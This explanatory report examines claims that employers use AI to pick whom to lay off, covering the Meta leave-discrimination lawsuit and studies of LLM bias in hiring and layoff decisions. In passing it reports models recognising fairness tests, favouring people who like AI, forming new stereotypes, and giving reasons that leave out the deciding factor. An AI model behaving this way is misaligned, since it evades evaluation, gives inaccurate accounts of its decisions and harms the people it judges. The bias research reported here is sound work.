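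*Seems a bit DOGE-y* (Kunkler, 2025), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, describes AutoRIF as a tool to assist people making layoff decisions and notes that it was unclear how DOGE had changed it. According to Raw Story, a former government HR official told WIRED that, even with automated systems, official guidance requires someone to confirm all the data manually and lets employees examine the resulting registers. Few private-sector employees can inspect the rankings used to lay them off.

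By May 2025 the new version was ready and was called the "Workforce Reshaping Tool", according to a Reuters report carried by DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster. Anonymous sources said it would work much faster than the manual process. Allwork.Space (2025) adds that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's HR agency, was about to begin demonstrations and user testing. These reports show that the government prepared the tool, but not that an agency used the new version to lay anyone off.

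In February 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) emailed federal workers to ask what they had accomplished in the past week. Three sources told NBC News that a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, would read the replies and determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical", NBC Bay Area reports. Elon Musk denied this, writing "No LLM needed here" and calling the email a check that employees had a pulse and could reply, according to uPolitics. No dismissal has been publicly traced to an AI's judgement of the replies.

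### Cases from 2026

The best-documented use of a chatbot in a dismissal involves Krafton, a video game publisher that had bought the studio Unknown Worlds. On 16 March 2026, a Delaware court ruled that Krafton had wrongfully dismissed three of the studio's executives while trying to avoid a payment of up to $250 million. The court ordered Krafton to reinstate the studio's chief executive, according to Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger's *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*. 404 Media's *CEO Asks ChatGPT How to Void $250 Million Contract* reports that Krafton's chief executive had used ChatGPT to plan the takeover, against the advice of the company's lawyers.

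Krafton's chief executive already knew whom he wanted to remove, so ChatGPT didn't select anyone. But the case shows how a lawsuit, here over a contract, can reveal chatbot conversations that a company had no reason to announce.

The evidence is weaker for a case at a legal technology start-up. *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'*, an IBTimes UK article, reports a former employee's claim that her boss based hiring and firing decisions solely on conversations with ChatGPT. She said staff found out because they shared accounts with him. She is anonymous and the article doesn't name the company, so her story is hard to check. If it is accurate, the boss still made the final decisions, but he may have done little more than approve what the chatbot suggested.

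In April, a former Oracle employee suggested that an algorithm might have targeted experienced staff with unvested stock, which they would receive only if they stayed. People Matters' *Oracle layoffs targeted employees with pending stock payouts, claims former worker* reports that she also wrote that she had "no specific inside knowledge". Oracle didn't comment on how it chose people. Even if she was right about the pattern, someone could have produced it by sorting a spreadsheet.

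The largest dispute of the year is over Meta's layoffs. Workers allege that AI chose who would be laid off, while the company says humans made every decision.

### Why are there so few confirmed cases?

A manager can count towards the 43% without appearing in the news. For example, newspapers probably wouldn't hear about it if Dana, the invented manager from earlier, forwarded a chatbot's three names to HR.

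If 100,000 managers had each let AI make one layoff decision, and one decision in 20,000 became public, there would be about five known cases. With 10,000 managers, there would probably be one or none. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a small change in the chance of discovery could change the number of known cases as much as a large change in how common the practice is. The shortage of cases is therefore only weak evidence against the 43% figure.

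One likely reason for the shortage is that employers keep quiet. Agapitov's candour brought Xsolla international criticism and at least one court claim, so other companies have little incentive to be as open. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in ITPro's *Meta used a ‘constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems’ to target workers*, expects that restrictions on AI in HR will lead most organisations either to hide their use of it or to go back to other systems.

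If few cases are known mainly because employers stay silent, cases should emerge through leaks and legal proceedings, and their number should jump wherever the law forces employers to disclose. The known cases fit the first prediction. Amazon's warehouse system came to light through a letter to a regulator, Xsolla's through a leaked email and Krafton's chats through a trial. In Europe, drivers for ride-hailing apps have used data-protection law to challenge automated dismissals in court. But cases would also emerge this way if the practice were rare, since a company that doesn't use AI has nothing to announce.

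Workers also seldom learn how their employer chose them, so they are probably often wrong about whether an algorithm was involved. Lawsuits are likely to be rare and to start from a visible pattern, such as many people on medical leave losing their jobs. The Meta case began that way, and CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* describes it as apparently the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. Those workers have a pattern to point to, but Human Resources Director's *How hard is it to prove AI-driven layoffs?* still presents proving AI's role in court as a challenge for them.

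Some employers may not know whether their managers used AI to make layoff decisions, as employment lawyers warned in Law and the Workplace in 2025. A company could sincerely deny using AI in a layoff even though some of its managers had consulted ChatGPT. In that case, managers would likely report more AI use than the HR department at the same company, and the evidence would likely be in chat histories rather than in HR software. No survey has compared the two groups within the same companies.

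*AI could soon be telling CEOs whom to lay off* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Michael Ioffe, chief executive of the software company Arist, predicted in November 2026 that AI agents could soon recommend major corporate decisions, including layoffs, with executives keeping the final say. Yet 59% of the managers surveyed in July said they already used AI to help decide layoffs. Informal use could also explain this difference, if Ioffe meant systems that a company officially adopts and the managers were mostly describing chatbots they consult themselves. But nearly half of the managers said their company encourages them to use AI, so much of this use may not be secret.

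The 43% may also be too high, given the weaknesses of paid online surveys. If overstatement is the main reason, a stricter question should produce a much lower figure, and disclosure laws would uncover few new cases. A pollster could ask managers to think of the last person they laid off, name the tool they used and say who checked its output.

These explanations can all be partly true. Some overstatement is likely, and informal chatbot use would rarely become public. Chat histories could help distinguish overstatement from unreported use. Krafton's chat histories ended up in court, and lawyers for laid-off workers can ask for similar records. If those records show that managers rarely asked chatbots for names even in disputed layoffs, that would be good evidence that the 43% figure is too high.

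## What is alleged about AI in Meta's 2026 layoffs?

Twenty-six current and former employees allege that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off in May 2026, and that its systems marked people down for time on medical or family leave. Meta says people made every decision. The judge hearing the case has not decided which account is true, and private arbitrators will probably have to.

The layoff covered about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of the workforce. Meta announced it in April, notified the affected workers on 20 May and planned to end the first jobs on 22 July. On 13 July, the 26 workers sued in a federal court in California under the names Doe 1 to Doe 26. They include engineers, managers, researchers and designers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. judge won't block Meta from laying off workers who filed AI*.

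According to *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, each plaintiff had taken or requested protected leave, faced interference when trying to take it, or requested or received a disability accommodation in the 24 months before the layoff. About half had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving, Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*.

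This shared history doesn't show that leave counted against anyone, because people who sue over leave will have taken or requested it. If 10% of Meta's staff had taken leave in those two years, a layoff that ignored leave would still have included about 800 people who had taken it. Meta has the records to check whether it disproportionately chose people who had taken or requested leave.

### The systems in the complaint

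The workers allege that Meta used a "constellation" of internal AI systems instead of relying on "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work", a phrase from the complaint quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). The table lists the systems Finet names in *Meta Faces First AI‑Driven Layoff Lawsuit Over Medical and Family Leave Bias* alongside Meta's answers in a sworn declaration of 23 July, which CXM describes. Linh Doan, a director in Meta's HR department, made the declaration.

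| System | What the workers allege | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Metamate, an internal assistant that runs on a large language model | Meta used it to help score and rank staff | AI assisted nobody in making selections |
| "Second-brain" agents, which draw on an employee's messages and documents to reproduce that person's work | Meta used them for the same purpose | Their training data was not a selection criterion |
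| Activity monitoring | Software turned keystrokes, screen content, browser history and email into a productivity score | HR and business leaders had no access to the monitoring tool's data |
| AI-usage dashboards, which count tokens (the chunks of text an AI model processes) | Low use counted against people, including those on leave | Neither token use nor AI adoption was a selection criterion |
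| AI-assisted performance reviews, including a program called Checkpoint | They largely replaced reviews by managers, and Checkpoint mainly measured AI adoption | AI did not calculate performance scores or rank employees |

The workers allege that Meta used these systems to identify the lowest performers and put them on the termination list. They say chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff that reviews would consider how much they used AI. They also say many employees' Checkpoint scores dropped sharply after a vacation or protected leave.

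Reuters reported in April that Meta was recording keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks to train AI, according to Engadget's *Former employees sue over Meta's alleged use of biased AI systems during*. This supports the claim that Meta collected such data, but not the claim that it used the data to choose whom to lay off. Doan says Meta launched the monitoring tool on 22 April, when the selection was already well underway. If so, the tool could have recorded at most four weeks of activity before the notices went out.

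The workers know much less about the last step, in which a person or software turned scores into a list of people to lay off. Judge William Orrick wrote that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", as Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*. The workers' lawyers have publicly asked current and former Meta employees to come forward if they know how the company used AI in the selection.

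One allegation doesn't depend on software. Ortutay and Olson report that a man with a serious health condition says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs. If that is true, a person knowingly linked his leave to the layoff, which is different from a score falling because he was away.

### How a score can penalise leave without medical data

In the July survey, 31% of managers who use AI for layoffs said they have it consider sick days or medical leave. The workers' central argument against Meta is that taking leave lowers many of the scores even if no one tells the AI about it, because those scores "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone who is away.

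Suppose Ana and Ben are engineers who each finish 10 tasks in every week they work. Over a 26-week period, Ana works every week and finishes 260 tasks. Ben is on parental leave for 13 of those weeks and finishes 130. A third engineer, Carl, works all 26 weeks but finishes only 7 tasks a week.

| Engineer | Weeks worked | Total tasks | Rank by total | Tasks per week worked | Rank by weekly output |
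|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 26 | 260 | 1 | 10 | Joint 1 |
| Carl | 26 | 182 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 13 | 130 | 3 | 10 | Joint 1 |

Ben loses his job if the company lays off whoever has the lowest total, but Carl loses his if it lays off whoever has the lowest output per week worked. Ben would have had to finish 20 tasks in each week he was there, twice Ana's pace, to match her total.

The program that ranks them needs only a count of finished tasks. It has no record of Ben's leave and no instruction to look for one, so a search of its inputs for medical data would find nothing. A manager using a spreadsheet would produce the same ranking, which is why *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a commentary by the law firm Holland & Hart, describes this as an old legal problem involving new technology.

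A two-week vacation would also lower the total, but only from 260 to 240. Protected leave lowers it more because it often lasts for months. The workers' lawyers also claim disparate impact, or discrimination in effect, because this kind of scoring hurts women more, since they take more leave for pregnancy and caregiving.

### Correcting for absence

In the example, the employer can correct the ranking by dividing each person's total by the weeks they worked and then ranking the results. Holland & Hart advises employers to adjust activity measures for protected absences in this way. One plaintiff alleges that Meta's system made no such adjustment, and that her AI-adoption score fell after her leave because the system treated those weeks as a gap in her use of AI instead of leaving them out.

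Dividing by weeks worked may not remove the whole effect. Suppose Ben needs two weeks to catch up when he returns and finishes only 5 tasks in each. His total falls to 120, or 9.2 per week worked, and he ranks below Ana again. The company could also leave out those two weeks, but if he had been away for 24 of the 26 weeks, it would have no weeks left to measure.

It also doesn't help someone who works every week but more slowly because of a disability. Tasks per hour would be fairer if that person worked reduced hours. If the disability slows the work itself, changing the time period won't fix the score, and the employer has to decide what output it can reasonably expect.

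A yearly rating is harder to adjust for leave than a task count. A manager gives one grade, such as "Met Most Expectations", for output, quality and perhaps the importance of the projects, and that grade can't be divided by the number of weeks worked. The manager may already have allowed for the leave, so a second adjustment would overcorrect. Or the manager may have compared half a year's work with a full year's expectations without noticing. Someone on leave may also have missed the big project that earned colleagues their high ratings.

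The manager could rate the person again using only the time worked, or the company could use the last rating from before the leave, although it may be out of date. Either way, the company has to do this before it draws up the layoff list. If Checkpoint scores had influenced Meta's yearly ratings, for example, correcting the dashboards in May would not have changed the ratings.

### The request to the court

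The workers didn't ask the court to decide whether Meta discriminated against them. Meta requires employees to sign an agreement that sends disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator hears each person's case separately and confidentially. The agreement has a narrow exception for temporary court orders. Companies typically use such exceptions to stop someone from taking trade secrets or clients, according to Wiessner.

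The 26 had already begun arbitration. They asked the court to keep them employed until their cases ended and an independent auditor had examined the layoff. The auditor would check whether leave, or any proxy for it, had been an input, then recalculate the scores with the effects of leave and accommodations removed and identify any plaintiff whose selection Meta couldn't justify on that basis.

The workers first sought a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have stopped Meta from completing the layoffs on 22 July. To get one, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award couldn't put right. At the hearing, their lawyer, Barbara Cowan, said there was "no do-over for bonding with a new baby". Meta's lawyer, Erin Connell, replied that the workers would lose only the employer's subsidy for their health insurance, not the insurance itself, and could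 recover the cost if they won.

Orrick denied the order on 17 July. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* lists the five harms the workers had claimed: the loss of health insurance, protected leave time, unvested stock, work visas, and any chance to undo the layoff once it was final. Orrick found that damages, back pay or similar relief in arbitration could remedy all of them except the loss of visas. Four of the workers held Meta-sponsored visas and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Orrick wrote that the loss of visas was probably irreparable harm but made no finding, and ordered Meta to explain how it had chosen those four.

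On the discrimination claims, Orrick found that the workers had raised "serious questions", which is a lower bar than showing that they would probably win. But they had no evidence to rebut Meta's denial, so he said he had to take the company at its word. He accepted Meta's account for the emergency request without finding that it was true. He also wrote that the two sides would have to exchange evidence in arbitration "to test the credibility of Meta's declarants", according to Black (2026), in *'Wave of the Future'*.

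### How Meta says it chose people

Meta responded to the order about the four visa holders with Doan's declaration of 23 July. She says business leaders made the selections using criteria that Meta had set beforehand. The criteria were job level, past performance, the latest performance rating, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and position in the management hierarchy. Leaders had to apply one or more of these to the group they were choosing from.

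She gives these reasons for the four selections:

- Doe 4, a scientist on parental leave when he was notified, had a lower performance record than the colleagues Meta kept. His 2025 rating was "Consistently Met Expectations", which Meta calls its lowest rating that isn't below expectations.
- Doe 26, also a scientist, had returned from parental leave less than two weeks before she was notified. Meta chose her by job level and then past performance, and cut nearly 40% of her team.
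- Doe 9, a designer with an approved accommodation, lacked specialised experience that the business had come to need.
- Doe 15, an engineer, had a rating of "Met Most Expectations", which Meta treats as below expectations. Meta says the rating came before his health condition and his leave request.

If the dates for Doe 15 are right, leave can't have lowered his rating, so his case fits the workers' central argument poorly. For Doe 4 and Doe 26, the possible effect of leave depends on how much of the rated period they were away. Leave that began in January 2026 couldn't have reduced anyone's output in 2025, but several months away during 2025 could have.

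Doan also says that 13 people in Doe 4's group who were on leave or had recently taken it kept their jobs. That is evidence against a blanket policy of removing people on leave, but it doesn't rule out a higher layoff rate for people who took leave. If there were 20 such people and Meta cut 7, it cut 35% of them, which would be striking if it cut only 10% of everyone else. If there were 14 and it cut only Doe 4, the rate was 7%.

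According to Doan, the leaders who made the selections couldn't see who had taken leave. This would make it harder to target those people, but it would also stop a leader from noticing that a low rating reflected a short working year. Somebody with access to the leave records would have had to correct the ratings beforehand, and a rule to assess everyone "uniformly" doesn't do that.

She denies that AI played any part in the selections. She says it didn't select anyone, help anyone select, calculate performance scores, rank employees or influence the criteria. But an HR director may not know whether any leader used Metamate to help decide.

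CXM notes that the declaration doesn't address whether employees' use of AI affected their performance ratings. Wiessner reports that Meta has elsewhere denied basing performance reviews on AI use. Both sides could be partly right. Leaders may have chosen every name themselves, as Meta says, but relied on ratings that were lower for people who had been on leave and used AI less. In that case, AI wouldn't have made the layoff decisions, but the workers' complaint about leave could still be valid.

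The court asked for explanations of only four selections, so Meta didn't have to give reasons for the other 22.

### The August hearing and arbitration

The workers' second request was for a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have kept them employed until their arbitrations ended. Orrick had said he might grant it if they found evidence that Meta had used AI improperly. Meta opposed the injunction on 10 August, arguing that it would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" and that the workers could get everything they wanted through arbitration, according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026).

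At the hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the workers were unlikely to get the injunction. The evidence so far hadn't persuaded him that they would probably win on the merits, and he thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, reports Miller (2026) in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*. This is consistent with his July finding of "serious questions", because a claim can deserve a full hearing and still be more likely to fail than succeed. He was speaking at a hearing about a temporary order, and did not find that Meta chose people fairly or without AI.

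Orrick said the workers could use arbitration to pursue their request for an independent audit. If an arbitrator orders one, the auditor could check whether anyone at Meta produced a ranked list, which data went into it, and whether correcting for leave would have changed who lost their jobs. Even if Meta is right that no AI scores existed, the auditor could examine the performance ratings.

The public may never see the results. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers but isn't involved in the case, told Wiessner that even an employee who proves a system discriminates cannot share that information with colleagues. Brian Markovitz, another employment lawyer, told Black that he expects arbitrators to decide all of these claims confidentially, with little effect on later cases. He also thinks arbitrators tend to favour companies that appear before them repeatedly. If so, a win for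 Meta would be weaker evidence that its account is true.

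## Does AI judge employees fairly?

Recent AI models treat men and women, and people of different races, about equally in most tests where researchers change only the name on a record. Few of those tests involve layoffs, and hardly any cover age or medical leave. Even an AI that treats every record alike will produce an unfair list if it ranks people by unfair reviews.

### How unfairness gets in

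The performance ratings given to an AI may already be unfair. Suppose Priya and Tom do equally good work, but their manager gives her 3 out of 5 and him 4. An AI that ranks staff by rating will put Priya lower, even if their names are hidden. Written reviews can have the same problem. *Unveiling Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) cites research showing that reviews of women contain more remarks that raise doubts, such as needless references to the stability of their personal lives, and less specific advice on how to improve. A chatbot that scores these reviews could easily count the doubts against the women.

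Deleting race, sex and age from a file doesn't help much if other details indicate them. A graduation year reveals someone's approximate age, and older staff often have longer tenure and higher pay. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested a subtler clue by adding one line to anonymous résumés that named an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly White university in the same city. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The line could also have signalled something else, such as prestige, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representations of race. In a layoff, a low output score can similarly be a proxy for medical leave, as the workers suing Meta allege.

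Training can also give a model preferences. Language models learn from internet text, then from examples of good answers written by people or older models. Rozado (2026) points out in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* that each stage can introduce bias, as can a developer's hidden instructions to the model. The bias may not involve a protected group. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes models that favour people who view AI positively, so an employee who complains in a self-review that the new chatbot wastes time could get a lower rating.

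A model can even form a new bias while in use. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. Models assigned candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and then got feedback on whether each choice had worked out. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed, but after one bad result the models tended to avoid the whole group for that job. Tech Brew reports that the models scored 65% higher than human players on a measure of how strongly each group ended up in a single type of job. Existing stereotypes can't explain this, because the groups were invented. A company that tells its AI how past hires turned out may run the same risk.

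Arbitrary details can influence the AI's choices. In Rozado's experiment, models choosing between two people for something desirable, such as a promotion, picked the one listed first 57% of the time. Wording matters too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert led models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to rate the same groups lower. A manager who asks a chatbot which employees "fit the team" least may therefore get different names from one who asks which produce least.

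The same request can also produce different names on different days, because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) notes that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers.

An arbitrary bias can disadvantage some groups more than others. If a manager pastes reviews into the AI in alphabetical order by surname and it favours whoever comes first, people whose surnames start with letters late in the alphabet lose out, and those surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

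### What a bias test involves

The standard test of fairness comes from research on human employers. Researchers send out pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name, then compare how many replies each group gets. With AI, they can repeat the comparison thousands of times on the same model.

Dana, the invented manager who asked a chatbot for her three weakest performers, could test the chatbot for bias in an afternoon. She would first run the twelve reviews many times in random order to see how much the list changes when the reviews stay the same. Then she would swap the men's and women's names and pronouns and run them all again. If people appear on the list more often when their review carries a woman's name, sex is affecting the result. She could test for age bias by changing only the birth dates.

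Dana would need two tests to check whether the AI treats parental leave fairly. The first is to add "on parental leave from March to June" to an otherwise unchanged review, which shows whether the AI penalises the mention of leave. The second is to also reduce that person's yearly total and check that their rank stays the same, which shows whether the AI makes allowance for lower output during an absence.

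Studies of bias usually report the average gap between two groups, which can hide many cases of unequal treatment. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically White name. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3 percentage points. But it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. Only the Black applicant got through in about 2,180 of those pairs, and only the White applicant did in about 1,460. These two kinds of error mostly cancel out in the average, but they still affect individual applicants.

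Researchers also need to check that a test can detect bias, because a test that finds none may just be too weak. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by planting disparities of known size in some of their results and checking whether their method found them. It reliably found the larger ones but not the smallest.

Another problem is that models can often detect tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The models also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference. The researchers got usable rankings only by mixing applications of different quality, and the models then identified the test 2% of the time.

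*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a model can also pass a fairness test because it can't tell good work from bad. Choosing employees at random, for example, would treat men and women equally. A sound test therefore includes some records that are clearly better than others and checks that the AI ranks them higher.

Some managers in the July survey said their company had tested its AI for bias. They could have meant anything from a test like this one to an assurance from the vendor.

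### A test that included layoffs

Rozado's experiment, published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, is unusual because it included a layoff decision. Twenty models each chose between two people in 24 situations. The chosen person gained something, such as a promotion, in half of the situations and lost something, such as a job or a home, in the other half. For the layoff, the models were given managers' assessments of two employees and picked the one to let go. Each pair appeared twice, with the male and female labels swapped the second time, so neither sex had better records overall.

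Across the 12 unfavourable situations, the models chose men in 51.3% of 23,991 decisions. The only situation that showed a statistically significant gender gap by itself was a dispute between romantic partners, in which the models blamed men more often. The models showed no significant gender gap when choosing whom to lay off. Their unfavourable choices also showed no significant gap between ethnic groups, and the order of names had little or no effect on those choices.

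The experiment included about 2,000 layoff decisions between a man and a woman, so chance alone could move the result by around 2 percentage points either way. It was probably too small to detect a lean as slight as 51.3%, but it would have detected a large one.

In the favourable situations, by contrast, the models chose women in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions, and promotions were among the situations with a significant gap. Deleting the field that stated each person's sex only reduced the figure to 54.1%, probably because the first names still revealed it. A gap in promotions could affect later layoffs, since employers such as Meta use job level as a criterion.

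The models favored women for promotions but were hardly more likely to lay off men. This is surprising because, when there are only two people, choosing who goes also decides who stays. The models' choices seem to depend on how the question is framed, so reversing a hiring result doesn't reliably predict a layoff.

Rozado used AI-written documents, which may be tidier than real assessments. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced. The experiment covered only sex and ethnicity.

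### What hiring tests show

Many more tests have examined hiring, and their results have changed as models have improved. In the study by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2023, clearly favoured White applicants. It advanced them to a phone interview 2.1 percentage points more often than Black applicants, and it favoured men by 1.9 points. Every later model either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants, and most favoured women.

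A study by An and colleagues (2025) also found small differences. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that several leading models gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, and Karvonen and Marks put the differences at 1% to 2%.

Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps when they made the task more realistic. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed almost all the bias. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

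The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. A manager who asks a chatbot why it chose someone for a layoff may likewise get a sensible answer that leaves out the deciding factor.

The newest models appear fairer. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex in the study by Gao and colleagues. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical decisions, and found no significant difference between groups in any of 36 planned comparisons. The effect of being listed first was at least as large as any effect of race or sex.

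| Test | Decision | Models | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Whether to interview | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | 111 real résumés in the main résumé test | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, with realistic details |
| Rozado | Layoffs and 11 other unfavourable choices | 20 models | 23,991 decisions | Men chosen 51.3% of the time |
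| Rozado | Promotions and 11 other favourable choices | The same 20 | 23,983 decisions | Women chosen 56.4% of the time |
| Gao and colleagues | Whether to offer a phone interview | 14 models from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs per model | GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.1 points; later models showed no significant gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending and medical priority | 5 models current in mid-2026 | 40,726 requests | No significant difference in 36 comparisons |

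Newer models may still be biased. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts, and Karvonen and Marks found little bias under those conditions even in older models. Nobody will know whether the 12-point gaps have gone until someone tests the newest models with the same realistic details.

Models can also favor one candidate over another for no good reason. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and let them decline to choose. Most models still picked one in more than 10% of cases. When the résumés openly indicated race and sex, for example through extracurricular activities, White men benefited from these unjustified choices less often than other groups (14% versus an average of 24%).

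### Gaps that a combined audit hides

The largest study of real decisions involves an older kind of AI, not a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants played online games, designed by a company called pymetrics, that measured traits such as attention and appetite for risk. For each job, software compared the applicants' play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommended them or didn't. The software had the weakness of learning from the people an employer already had.

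US regulators often start with the four-fifths rule, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A result below 0.8 is a warning sign if the gap is also statistically significant. Across all the jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes.

The researchers got a different result when they checked each position separately. About 11% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. For Asian applicants, 5% of positions failed. These positions failed even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built. The combined figure had averaged them with the positions that passed. The true numbers may be higher, because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race.

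A layoff audit could make the same mistake. A company might lay off men and women equally overall while one department lays off mostly women and another mostly men.

The four-fifths rule is also easier to pass in a layoff if the company compares the rates at which it keeps people instead of the rates at which it lays them off. Suppose it lays off 10% of men and 20% of women. It keeps 90% of men and 80% of women, a ratio of 0.89, which is above the 0.8 threshold. The company passes even though women lose their jobs at twice the rate of men. A significance test would still detect the gap in a large workforce.

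Even that won't work in a small team. If Dana's team has six men and six women and all three people on the list are women, the list looks bad, but a random draw would pick three women about 9% of the time. Researchers have had the same problem with language models. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* reports that selection ratios in one hiring study were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Dana can learn much more by swapping the names and running the reviews again.

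### Do hiring results apply to layoffs?

Tests of AI in hiring only partly show whether it would judge employees fairly in a layoff. A hiring test usually gives the AI a short profile of a stranger, in which the name may be the only clue to race or sex. In a layoff, the AI may have years of reviews of someone the manager knows. The extra detail could make the name matter less, because there is more evidence of how well the person works, but it could also provide more clues to age, health and family life.

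Applicants write their own résumés, but managers write employees' reviews. If a manager has underrated Priya for three years, changing her name to Peter leaves the low ratings in place, and the AI will rank Peter just as low. The name-swap test then finds no bias. It can measure only the bias that the AI adds, so an employer also has to check the reviews for bias, for example by comparing ratings with output for people in the same job.

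The way a question is asked also affects how fairly a model judges people. In an earlier résumé study, Rozado found that models favoured women when they compared two candidates side by side, but came closer to equal treatment when they scored each one separately. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model could favour women for a job and still recommend lower pay for them. A model that shows no bias in one of these tasks could still be biased when it ranks a team of twelve for a layoff.

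The largest gap in the evidence is on age, pregnancy and disability, the traits most likely to cause trouble in a layoff. Karvonen and Marks, Gao and colleagues, Rozado, and Vohra and Ravikiran didn't test any of them. Kamruzzaman and Kim did study disability, in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), and Karvonen and Marks cite their work as evidence of bias against disabled candidates. But their study was about hiring, where the disability appears on a form given to the AI. In a layoff, an employee's file may also contain months of absence and the lower output that went with them.

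A large employer could fill much of this gap with its own data. It could take the reviews from a past layoff, remove any record of who was laid off, and have several current chatbots rank each team under different names, ages and leave histories. It could also reorder the reviews to see how often that alone changes the ranking.

### Is AI fairer than a manager?

AI can judge employees fairly if the data are good and someone tests it, and it can be fairer than people. A study of 108 large US companies found that employers contacted applicants with typically White names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with typically Black names. Gao and colleagues, who based their test of AI models on that study, found a larger gap in GPT-3.5 but smaller gaps in several newer models. The comparison is rough because the employers handled full applications and the models saw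 short profiles.

Managers' ratings of their own staff have other flaws. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) notes that managers tend to be too generous and to give most people a middling score. Middling scores create many of the ties a company has to break in a layoff. Language models have much the same habits when there is no clear standard to judge by. With objective performance data, they do better than people, according to *AI as the evaluator* (IZA@LISER Network, 2026), a summary of the research. The case for AI is therefore strongest in jobs with reliable measures of output, and weaker where it only rereads what managers wrote.

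AI can also rate work more consistently than people do. In *From Text to Insight*, Li, Zhou and Xu found that GPT-4 rated written work about as well as human raters, with less variation. The 2026 version of the paper extends the comparison to 744 pieces of work and newer models, including GPT-5. But these were separate pieces of work, which are easier to rate than an employee's whole year. A model can also be consistent but unfair, for example if it always marks down the same group.

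A better argument for AI is that an employer can test and correct it. An employer can have a program rank the same team a thousand times overnight under different names, which no manager could do. Karvonen and Marks corrected some of the models they tested by finding the internal patterns that correspond to race and sex and setting them to a neutral value. This cut the gaps to under 2.5 points, and usually under 1. A manager using ChatGPT can't do this because it requires access to the model's inner workings, but can remove names, shuffle the order and average several runs, as Rozado recommends.

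Unlike one manager's bias, a flaw in a popular model can affect thousands of teams at once. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. If many employers use the same few chatbots for layoffs, a chatbot that misjudges someone's record at one company may make the same error at the next.

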